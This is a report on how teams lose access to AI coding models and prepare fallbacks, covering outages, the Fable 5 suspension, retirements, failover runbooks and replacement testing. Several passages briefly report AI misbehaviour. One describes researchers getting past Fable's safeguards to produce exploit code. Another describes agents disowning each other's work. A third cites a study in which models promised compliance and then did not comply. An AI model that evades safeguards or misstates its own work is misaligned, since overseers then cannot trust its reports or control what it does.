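Code may help a weaker model more than written advice does. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested three weaker agents in obscure programming languages, giving them written strategies drawn from the sessions of strong agents, mainly Opus 4.6. The text alone helped little. Adding a small library of helper code worked better, which suggests that the weaker agents understood the strategies but couldn't build the tools to use them. This supports Every's advice to turn the fixed steps of a procedure into scripts.

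### Which content is worth writing

These results support documenting only a few kinds of information. A weaker model benefits from facts that it can't get from the code, steps that a strong model would take without being told, and a record of what has already failed. A correction to Kim's wrong help message, for example, would have been useful. The weaker model gains little from a description of folders that it can list itself.

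Length matters less than content, up to a point. Arman and Molybog got the same result with 38 words as with 664 words containing the same five facts. In *SkillsBench*, short and standard-length skills raised success by 19.0 and 21.5 points, but the most exhaustive ones raised it by only 0.7. The long ones may have covered different tasks, so length may not be the cause. A large collection also makes it harder to find the right document. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents did substantially worse when they had to pick the useful skills out of a set that included irrelevant ones, so the context file should list which runbook to use for each job.

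Generated documents also omit more than a reader would notice. Arman and Molybog had one session of a mid-sized model describe a source file and another rebuild the file from the description alone. Across eleven files, the rebuilt versions passed an average of 32% of the original tests, and four passed none. This measure is harsh because one faulty import can make every test fail, and a better prompt later led to a perfect score. But the original descriptions often left out an exact output message, a required import, or a rule such as "this value never changes", and a reader would have had trouble spotting a missing rule.

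Documents can also cause errors when they go out of date. In the earlier experiments by Xu and Wu and by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents followed outdated conventions and commands. The coding handovers above happened immediately, before the records could go out of date, so their results probably overstate how useful a six-month-old note would be.

These studies also leave out the person who owns the project. An owner who has delegated both the building and the documentation may not know whether a new model's answer is right, and no context file can fix that. In the veterinary example, only the developer could say what counted as approval. The owner can check for this problem by writing down the expected result of each answer-key task before seeing the model's version. If the owner can't predict a result, they are relying on the model to explain that part of the system.

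### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would have a strong model build and run several dozen small services for a few weeks, each with realistic traps such as a second scheduler or a misleading help message. The model would then write its documents before anyone revealed the test tasks. A weaker model would take over under one of six conditions:

- the repository alone
- a standard generated context file
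- the strong model's first-draft documents
- the same documents after a cold-start test and corrections
- the saved session logs
- the corrected documents and the logs together

The strong model would attempt the same tasks from the repository alone, to show how much of the gap the documents close. Half the tasks would be routine jobs that the documents cover, and half would be surprises, such as an outside service changing its data format. The researchers would count serious mistakes and human hours as well as successes, then repeat the test after three months of changes to the code.

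Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% with 80% probability takes about 390 independent runs per condition, or roughly 2,300 for all six. Runs on the same service aren't fully independent, so the experiment would need more, but Ganz and colleagues managed 58,000 runs on a simpler question.

How well the weaker model handles unexpected problems matters most. If corrected documents help with those too, a team can reasonably plan to fall back on a much cheaper model. If they help only with routine jobs, the weaker model can keep the service running on an ordinary day, but the team will still need a person or another strong model when something unexpected breaks.

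## How access to a model ends, and how users respond

A team that has to fall back on a weaker model will cope better with two months' warning than with none. How much warning it gets depends mostly on why access ends.

| What ends access | Usual warning | Example | What usually still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | 46 minutes of errors at Anthropic on 4 May 2026 | Other vendors, sometimes other models |
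| Blocked account | None | Organisations that Anthropic paused by mistake on 7 October 2026 | Other vendors |
| Government order | None | Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 | The vendor's older models |
| Change of plan or price | A week to a month | Gemini CLI on 18 June 2026 | A paid API key |
| Commercial dispute | Weeks | OpenAI's notice to Cursor | The same models, bought directly |
| Scheduled retirement | Two weeks to a year | Claude 3 Haiku, after 60 days' notice | The vendor's newer models |

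The right fallback depends on why access ended. In June, switching to an older Claude model was enough to keep working, but that would not have helped an organisation that had lost its entire Anthropic account.

### Outages and blocked accounts

Outages are common but mostly short. Pingoru's *Claude API Outage History*, which draws on Anthropic's status page, lists 104 incidents since 18 March 2026, lasting about 40 hours in total, or 23 minutes each on average. That is more than ten incidents a month. Pingoru's own figure of 4.3 a month is too low because it divides by two years, although the records start in March. The incidents took up less than 1% of the period, and even that overstates the lost service, because it includes more than six hours for a delay in crediting payments, which probably affected only customers who were short of credit.

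The worst cases last longer. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) records that errors on 25 February lasted almost two and a half hours and also affected Claude Code. Waiting is sensible for most coding work, but it doesn't suit a job that runs unattended at a fixed hour, such as the veterinary practice's evening reminders.

Sometimes a model keeps running but one way of reaching it fails. *Incident History*, a copy of Claude's status records, reports that in March 2026 a database fault blocked new sign-ins to Claude Code for nearly three hours while API traffic continued normally. A developer with an API key could have kept working in another harness. Switching to a second vendor may not help if both vendors depend on the same supplier. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025) records a three-hour outage in November 2025 that Anthropic traced to an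 outside supplier.

A vendor can also block one customer while the model runs normally for everyone else. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* records that on 7 October 2026 Anthropic wrongly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limits and refused their requests in the API, Claude Code and its other products. A ban for a suspected breach of the terms of service would have the same effect and could take longer to resolve than a billing error. The only fallback is an account with another vendor, set up beforehand.

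### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Anthropic said in a statement that at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those it employed. Fortune (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

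Customers could not have predicted the recall from their own work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic argued that this did not justify a recall, because every other model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

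The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable on its own platforms the next day, almost three weeks after the suspension began. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

When Fable came back, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it flags a request, Fable users see a notice and Opus 4.8, a weaker model, handles the request instead, so Opus may still do some of a project's debugging. Anthropic also postponed its planned switch to usage-based charges, letting subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July.

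The older model from the same vendor was the quickest fallback, and Gene Kim's agents ended up using it in the middle of their work. Another vendor's newest model would have been less certain to be available. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time, to vetted partners. An order aimed at the most capable models can affect several vendors at once, so at least one fallback should be a model that has been on the market for a while.

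Governments can also place restrictions on customers. Earlier in 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check the nationality of the people who use their AI tools, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. If a future order limited a model to US citizens, a company with staff from several countries would need to know immediately who could still use it.

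### Disputes and discontinued products

SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying its models to the editor, with a proposed shutoff on 12 November. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Its agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner, and the 76 days' notice it gave was the longest the contract provided. OpenAI also said it would not give Cursor any new models before the shutoff.

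Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) that OpenAI extended access on 12 November instead of shutting it off, and that the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. The editor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the whole GPT-6 family.

A team that rebuilt its way of working in October had therefore gone to unnecessary trouble, but doing nothing meant relying on two hostile companies to settle in time. Constantin notes that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys, at standard prices. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Cursor also still had Claude, and that Anthropic said within hours that it would increase the computing power behind it. With little effort, a team could have set up a key and tried it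 in September, then waited until early November to decide whether to move.

Google gave some Gemini CLI users less time, announcing on 19 May 2026 that the tool would stop working on 18 June for free users and Pro and Ultra subscribers. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that it stopped working for them. Organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences and anyone with a paid API key kept their access. The models were still available, but many people lost the harness they used to reach them.

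Google offered these users Antigravity CLI as a replacement and warned that it would lack some of Gemini CLI's features at first. The announcement lists skills, hooks, subagents and extensions among the features that were kept. It doesn't list permission rules, so anyone who had written deny rules for Gemini CLI should try a forbidden command in the new tool before trusting it. Users could have avoided the move, at least for a while, by paying for an API key.

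### Who sets a retirement date

Scheduled retirement is the most predictable way to lose a model, but vendors differ in how much notice they promise. Hyungjin Lukas Kim compares their policies in *When the Model Retires* (2026). OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google publishes the earliest date it might shut a model down, and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews. Preview models are therefore a poor choice for anything that has to keep running.

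Pinning a model version does not keep it available, because every request to that version fails once the vendor shuts it down. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but that doesn't let customers keep using them.

Companies that resell access set their own end dates, which can be earlier than the vendor's. The data platform Snowflake announced in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* that it would end access to Claude Opus 4 on 1 May, about six weeks before Anthropic's own shutdown on 15 June. On 13 January, GitHub gave users of its Copilot assistant five weeks' notice that it would drop Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. A vendor can also retire a model in one of its products and keep it in another. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users therefore need to follow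 the notices of the service they connect to.

### How late developers switch

Most developers seem to ignore these notices until the date has passed. Hyungjin Lukas Kim searched public GitHub projects for commits that moved a program away from a retired model and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these, 3,933 were made after the model had shut down. Two researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62% to be genuine moves. The rest were mostly updates to lists of models or to documentation. After correcting for this, Kim estimates that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. In the uncorrected data, half came more than 39 days after it, and popular projects moved no sooner than obscure ones.

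A commit after shutdown doesn't always mean a service broke. The researchers classed 40% of the genuine late moves as repairs and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault. Another 14% tidied up lists of models, which a project might do months after it stopped using the model. Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that about a third of all moves were clearly repairs after a shutdown. The true share is probably higher, because a developer who writes "update model" in a commit message may be fixing a dead service. In the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns, developers also made such changes at 25 times the earlier weekly rate, which points to real failures.

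Longer notice goes with earlier action, but the relationship is less solid than it first appears. These are uncorrected figures for some of the retirements in the study:

| Retired model or service | Notice | Moves made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 days | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
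| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 days | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

Hyungjin Lukas Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late move by roughly three-quarters. By that estimate, tripling the notice would lower a late share of 86% to under 60%. But much of the effect comes from the Assistants API, which was an interface for building applications, not a model. Developers had to rewrite code to replace it, which takes planning, and that may explain better than the longer notice why they moved on time. Most developers apparently move late even with half a year's notice. In the other five OpenAI retirements with enough data, they had six to eight months, and about 78% of the moves were still late, compared with 86% under Anthropic's much shorter notices.

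The amount of work involved doesn't explain the delay either. Programs that only send prompts to a model needed a median of six added lines, and those built around agents and tools needed 63, but both were late about equally often (73% and 72%). Many developers may never have seen the notice. Vendors send it to the account that created the API key, which sometimes belongs to a contractor who has left. Several developers learned of a retirement from the error message.

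In 14 of the 180 genuine moves (8%), the model's retirement had caused a silent failure. The program's error handling caught the vendor's refusal and returned what looked like an ordinary result, such as an apologetic chat message or an empty answer. One program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" for every picture. The 8% covers only failures that somebody noticed and fixed, so the real figure is likely to be higher. A program that depends on a model should report an error when the model doesn't answer, even if a polite substitute looks better to customers.

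In 94% of the moves, developers had to edit the source code because they had written the model's name directly into it, and about a quarter of the moves changed the name in three or more files. The 94% is probably too high, because a team that keeps the name in a setting outside the repository can switch models without making a commit, so its move wouldn't appear in the data. A team can easily prepare for a move by keeping the name in one setting and having its automated tests check it against the vendors' published retirement dates, so that the tests start failing a month before the model is retired. Changing the name isn't always enough, however, because a replacement model may reject parameters that the old one accepted.

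Of the moves with a known destination, 8% went to a different vendor and another 16% added a second vendor alongside the first. Developers whose service had broken were no more likely than others to leave their vendor. These figures are weak evidence of how hard it is to change vendors, because a vendor that retires a model normally names a successor, and most people switch to it. After a government order or an account ban, there may be no successor.

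Among 85 projects that went through more than one model retirement, 73% of the moves to another model were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards, although the median delay fell from 45 days to 22. Projects that already sent their requests through a gateway were late nearly as often as the rest.

### Models that never reach the public

Companies may also never offer their strongest models to users. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's "Model 2" is a partial precedent. In August, the company said that its staff used the model heavily for coding and other work and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*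 (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 isn't evidence of a new policy.

This kind of restriction wouldn't interrupt anyone's work, because a project can't depend on a model it never had. But vendors would still retire older models, and the replacements might improve more slowly. Teams would also have a weaker model for writing documentation and searching their code for flaws than the vendor's own engineers use. Some of these restrictions may be temporary. In August, OpenAI was holding back its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, but by December the model was available in Grok Build.

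Withdrawing a model after release would be much more disruptive. If a vendor decided that a public model was too dangerous and moved it to internal use, its customers would be in the same position as Fable's users in June, possibly with no return date. Even a team that expects a better model within a few months should be wary of building anything that only the newest model can maintain.

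## Four ways to keep a fallback

Users can prepare for the loss of a model in four ways, which protect against different events. They can switch to another model from the same vendor, keep an account with a second vendor, run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on their own hardware, or stay with one vendor and plan how to get back to work quickly.

| What happens | Another model, same vendor | Second vendor | Open-weight model, own hardware | One vendor, repair plan |
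|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model has an outage | Works | Works | Works | Wait |
| The whole vendor is down | Fails | Usually works | Works | Wait |
| The vendor blocks the account | Fails | Works | Works | Stop until a new account is ready |
| An order removes one model | Works | Works | Works | Move after a delay |
| An order covers all top models | An older model may work | An older model may work | Depends on the order | Move after a delay |
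| The vendor retires a model | Works | Works | Not affected | Move before the date |

### Another model from the same vendor

Switching to another model from the same vendor takes almost no preparation. The account, key, harness and contract stay the same, and the user changes one setting. Switching also helps in outages that affect some models more than others, such as the half hour of API errors that OpenAI (2026) recorded on 4 March.

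Gene Kim's agents fell back this way on 12 June, and the switch went badly, partly because nobody had chosen when to make it. O'Reilly reports that with Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, sending a single keystroke could take six minutes. The two new Opus sessions that started from the documents did much better than the ones that had changed models mid-conversation. So it is safer for a harness to stop when its model becomes unavailable and let the user start a new session on the backup.

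Some users can also reach the same model through another company's cloud. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI's own service stopped answering requests to its GPT models for 76 minutes, but Microsoft's Azure service, which offers the same models, was unaffected, according to Pingoru's *Relevance AI incident* (2026). Switching clouds keeps the model's behaviour the same, but doesn't help if the developer withdraws the model everywhere, as Anthropic did with Fable.

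### A second vendor

A second vendor protects against blocked accounts as well as outages. The main objection is the effort of switching, and reports of that effort vary widely.

Kim had avoided trying anything except Claude Code because he expected switching to be like his old moves between macOS and Windows, which took two days and which he regretted halfway through. When he tried Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, switching took almost no effort. His skills and prompts worked there too, and he now uses Codex more than half the time.

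By contrast, the delivery company DoorDash told US congressional investigators that replacing one Chinese open-weight model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But DoorDash said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately.

These accounts are compatible. Kim's instructions were ordinary text that another strong agent could read, and he was there to notice mistakes. A program built around one model may depend on that model's exact output format, speed and price, and nobody reads each answer. A company's developers may therefore switch in a day while its product needs months. That may be one reason so few applications change vendor when a model is retired.

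Using several vendors every day makes switching easier. Gonzalez De Cruz's forum post *When Fable got pulled, only 10% of my stack noticed* describes using Fable only for diagnosis and planning, and cheaper models from several other companies for building. When Fable became unavailable, only the diagnosis and planning stopped. The 10% is one user's estimate. Working this way shows whether the other models can do their jobs, but it also means more accounts to secure and more companies that see the code.

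Shared suppliers remain a weakness. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance error at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and the API for almost seven hours, according to OpenAI (2026). Any other AI company relying on the same part of that provider's network could have been disrupted too.

### An open-weight model on the user's own hardware

No vendor can switch off an open model that a user has downloaded and runs independently. The best open models are also only a few months behind the leading closed ones on benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's benchmark score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds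 an average gap of four months since January 2026.

By Raschka's measure, Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, so Kimi scores higher than Fable 5. Someone who lost Fable 5 in June could now download a model that does better on this index, but the index doesn't show whether that model could operate Kim's tools.

The hardware is expensive. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) concludes that the new model has the same base. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Holding them requires eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and long conversations need more. At $3 per chip per hour, renting eight for a year costs about $210,000. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's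 hosted version costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price, $210,000 would buy 21 billion output tokens.

A small team can instead store the weights and rent chips only when it needs them. At Railway's storage price, 1.4 terabytes costs about $21 a month. The team should practice starting the model once, because a stored model that nobody has started may not start in an emergency. A team that runs its own model also has to maintain the systems around it. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source models and traced the main reliability problems to configuration, deployment and the surrounding software, not to the models. Infrastructure was also the primary cause of incidents in Microsoft's own language-model services, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*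 (2025).

Smaller models need far less. One with 30 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good workstation. But in Gloaguen and colleagues' test of context files, an agent using a model of that size solved far fewer tasks than Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5.

Kim's warning that governments might ban some local models is now more concrete. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The proposal is not law, and most small companies do neither kind of work. A federal contractor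 choosing a fallback should still prefer an American model, although that currently means accepting one about three months further behind.

The chairs also warn that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Either change would mostly affect future versions. A user should save a copy of the licence along with the weights.

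Some users may already depend on a Chinese model without knowing it. Cursor's Composer 2 runs on a base model from Moonshot, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the model. A company that kept Moonshot's Kimi as its backup for Composer 2 could lose both to a rule restricting Chinese models.

### One vendor and a repair plan

Staying with one vendor makes sense if the work can wait. Most outages are short, and a developer can spend the time reading the agent's recent changes. Codex stores its sessions on the user's computer and can resume them after an outage, according to *Nine Outages in Seven Days* (2026), a guide to keeping Codex running through outages. The developer also has fewer keys that an intruder could steal and only needs to learn how one vendor's models behave.

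The plan can fit on a page and should list every job that uses the model, how to pause each one, and how to do the urgent ones by hand. At the veterinary practice, for example, staff could send the evening's reminders with the command-line tool. The plan also needs a deadline for starting to move, such as one working day without a return date from the vendor. Without one, a team might have spent almost three weeks in June waiting for Fable.

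The weakness of this option is that opening an account, getting it approved and agreeing how the vendor will handle customer data can take days. A team can do all of that in advance without building anything that uses the second vendor.

### Whether a second vendor pays for itself

Suppose a vendor is down 0.5% of the time, which is roughly what Anthropic's incident record suggests. That is about 44 hours a year. If a second vendor is equally reliable and fails independently of the first, both are down 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

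Shared causes make this figure much higher. If a tenth of each vendor's downtime comes from a failure that hits both at once, the two are down together for 4.38 hours from that cause. Each vendor is down for another 0.45% of the time, and these outages overlap by chance for about 11 minutes. The total is about 4.6 hours, or 21 times the figure for independent failures.

Slow switching wastes about as much time. At Anthropic's rate of about 120 incidents a year, a user who takes two minutes to switch each time loses another four hours.

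Ignoring switching time, adding a second vendor that shares some failures with the first avoids about 39 hours of downtime a year. Whether this is worth paying for depends mainly on how much an hour of downtime costs. Suppose testing and maintaining the fallback takes one eight-hour day per quarter at $100 an hour, or $3,200 a year after the initial set-up. An online service that loses $300 per hour of downtime would avoid $11,760 in losses a year, so the fallback is clearly worth it.

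For four developers who use a coding agent 40 hours a week, about 9.3 of those 39 hours fall during working time. If an outage halves their output and each developer's time also costs $100 an hour, the team loses $200 per hour, or about $1,870 a year. Losing the vendor for a long time would leave an unprepared team at half speed for a week, a loss of $8,000. A one-in-ten yearly chance of that raises the total expected loss by $800 to $2,670, which is less than the fallback costs. If the chance were one in five, the total would be $3,470 and the fallback would just about pay for itself.

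A cheaper version suits this team better. The team would keep an account with a working key and try it for an hour each quarter. This would cost $400 a year and prevent much of the delay after a long loss of access to the model.

### Switching over, step by step

Failover means switching to a backup when the main service stops working. GitLab, which hosts software projects, publishes the runbook its engineers use when a vendor behind its Code Suggestions feature fails. The feature has two parts, code generation and code completion, and each needs a different failover procedure.

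For code generation, an engineer types one command in the company's Slack to turn on a feature flag that changes the model and vendor. For code completion, GitLab normally sends 75% of requests to the model Codestral on the hosting service Fireworks and 25% to Codestral on Google's Vertex. To leave Fireworks, an engineer changes these percentages to 0 and 100 in a settings file and deploys the change. Completion also has a flag with almost the same name as the generation flag, but it doesn't change the model, so someone who remembers only the generation procedure could turn it on and think the switch had worked.

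A complete failover has seven steps.

1. Detect the failure. Monitor how many requests fail or take too long, and regularly send a small request with a known answer. Error messages can mislead. When OpenRouter (2026), a gateway service, had a database problem in February, customers received "401" errors, which normally mean that a key is invalid. Some of them spent the outage checking their own keys.

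2. Limit retries. During one of its outages, OpenAI found that repeated requests had temporarily increased the traffic. Retries also multiply when several programs make them. If a harness tries a request five times and a gateway tries each of those twice, the vendor can receive ten requests instead of one. GitLab's sample settings allow a single retry. A program should never automatically repeat an action such as a payment without checking whether the first attempt went through.

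3. Choose a backup with enough capacity. GitLab's quota on Vertex is 2.2 million input tokens per minute in each region, but peak demand in Europe is about 5.4 million. Vertex can therefore handle only about 40% of the peak, and the runbook warns that sending it everything will cause errors. If both hosts fail, engineers can add Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different quality and speed. They could also use it for the 60% that Vertex can't handle, although the runbook doesn't suggest this.

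4. Translate the tool calls. Vendors use different formats. OpenAI's API sends a tool's arguments as a string of text, for example, while Anthropic's sends them as a structured object. Since February 2026, Codex has accepted only OpenAI's newer format, so a local model whose server uses the older one needs a translator in between. Check some translated calls by hand, because losing an argument such as "preview only" would change what a command does.

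5. Carry over the state of the work. Start a new session and give it a handover note of the kind described earlier, plus a list of actions already taken outside the repository. If six of 17 reminders have gone out, the new model has to know which six.

6. Record which model acted. In June, one of Kim's agents argued with itself across two models, each trying to disown the other's work. The harness's log should therefore name the vendor and the host as well as the model version. At GitLab, both Codestral hosts report the same engine name, and engineers have to tell them apart by small differences in the model name.

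7. Return carefully. During the July outage, OpenAI's services first recovered at 11:16 a.m., but a second wave of errors lasted until 2:26 p.m. A system that went back at the first sign of recovery would have failed again. Send a few test requests first, wait until they have succeeded for a while, and let running tasks finish on the backup. GitLab's engineers then turn off the flag or restore the old weights.

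### The gateway as a new point of failure

A gateway sits between an application and several vendors and can send requests to any of them. It can automate much of this procedure. *Nine Outages in Seven Days* recommends one for Codex, which shows an error when its vendor fails but doesn't switch to another vendor by itself. The gateway Portkey stops using a vendor when errors or delays pass a set limit, then sends test requests to check whether the vendor has recovered.

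But every request now depends on the gateway as well. OpenRouter's two outages in February 2026 lasted 38 and 35 minutes. Their combined length is more than five times the 13 minutes a year that two vendors would both be down if their outages were independent. Users should keep a way to reach at least one vendor directly.

A gateway also holds the keys to every vendor, which makes it attractive to thieves. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that developers often install from PyPI, the main public Python package repository. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two LiteLLM versions there that stole credentials from the computers that installed them. The attackers had obtained a publishing token through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used on its own code.

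PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious packages in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer period is more believable, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, and many users had pinned an older version and could not have received the malicious ones. Many downloads come from automated systems, so the number of victims is unknown.

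LiteLLM improved its security after this attack but was compromised again on 21 October. LiteLLM reports that its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version. A fixed list of package versions had protected users of the official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program, in March, but the October attack reached them too (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). The attack began with a key that the company had accidentally published in May. The company removed the file containing it but never revoked the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the malicious version's upload, the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon cloud logins.

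Checking for a valid signature would not have warned anyone in October. Waiting before installing new versions would have helped both times, because the malicious packages stayed on PyPI for only a few hours. PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore any version less than three days old and using a lock file that records a checksum (a fingerprint of the contents) for every package. Security fixes need an exception to the delay, and LiteLLM has needed several such fixes, including one for a flaw in the code that checks users' keys.

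After a theft like this, a team has to replace every key in the gateway at once, which could cut the team off from all its vendors. The team should therefore keep one emergency key with a low spending limit somewhere the gateway can't read. A team that switches vendors only a few times a year may be better off without a gateway, since it can change a setting by hand.

### Notice and exit terms

A contract can give a customer time to leave, though it can't stop an outage or a government order. The notice period should be longer than the time the customer needs to replace the model. If a hosted model were as deeply embedded as DoorDash's, the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises before retiring a model would be about four months too short.

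The contract should cover a change of owner as well as retirement. The Cursor dispute began with a change of owner, and according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), Anthropic had earlier restricted Claude in the editor Windsurf when OpenAI tried to buy it. Anyone who gets a model through another product should ask what happens if either company is sold. Gateways can be sold too; the security company Palo Alto Networks announced in April 2026 that it intended to buy Portkey.

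A customer with enough bargaining power should ask for:

- separate notice periods for retirement, price changes and a change of owner
- a named contact and a deadline for reviewing a suspended account
- continued access during the notice period, at the same price and usage limits
- the right to export logs, prompts, test results and any customised model

A refund for the hours lost to an outage is worth much less than a fallback. A team that spends $500 a month on a model pays about 68 cents an hour, so a full refund for a three-hour outage would be about $2.

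Small customers usually have to accept the standard terms, but they can choose products that are easy to leave. Using their own API key also gives them a direct agreement with the model's vendor. Companies that download open models may have no contract. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid them nothing. Companies without a contract aren't entitled to notice, but they can keep running the copies they have for as long as the licence and the law allow.

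## Testing a replacement model and rolling back a bad upgrade

Replacing a model can take one changed line in a settings file. The agent may then behave differently, even though its instructions, tools and saved notes stay the same, and the user can't know whether it will without testing it.

### The same instructions with three different models

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same role description and the same three memories of having resisted pressure to cut corners. The tasks came from PACT, a benchmark of workplace decisions in 12 regulated domains. In each three-turn run, the researchers asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a case with several options to choose from, and then challenged its choice. A fourth model scored both what the model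 had said it would do and the decisions it made.

The study ran 96 cases five times on each of three models under four set-ups, for a total of 5,760 runs. In every run, the model promised strong or absolute compliance. After the challenge, with the role description and memories loaded, GLM-5.3-Flash complied in 93.8% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and Gemma4-31B in 97.1%. Asking a replacement model whether it will follow the rules is therefore useless as a test, because these models also promised to comply in the runs where they later didn't.

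Gemma differed from GLM by 3.3 percentage points and from DeepSeek by 2.5, while repeat runs of the same model showed no significant difference. The 2.5-point result is fragile because its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 5.3 and the researchers didn't correct for testing several pairs. GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, but they may not be interchangeable. The interval includes a gap of 3.5 points, and two models with the same average can fail on different cases.

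The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance from 91.2% to 97.1% but had no measurable effect on the other two models. A context file that a team has spent weeks improving for one model may therefore do nothing for the next. Kang and colleagues also tried telling each model that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not, which made no measurable difference.

The decisions were multiple-choice, so the study says little about how a coding agent would act with real tools.

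### Replacing the model in a working product

The strongest evidence for treating a replacement as a change of settings comes from Verint, a customer-service software company that tested one thoroughly. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The service has to answer only from the texts it receives, return its answer in a fixed XML format, and indicate when it can't answer. Verint has to replace a model like this roughly once a year.

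The company narrowed the choice in six steps.

1. Keep only models that pass internal checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. Eleven did.
2. Drop those that can't keep to the output format. Both of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models failed here. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples to the prompt fixed it.
3. Count correct answers and refusals, and compare them with the old model's.
4. Drop models that are less accurate, refuse more often or respond too slowly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accurate but took 1.9 seconds on the company's own questions, against 1.1 for the old model.
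5. Check the style, for example by searching for stock phrases such as "according to".
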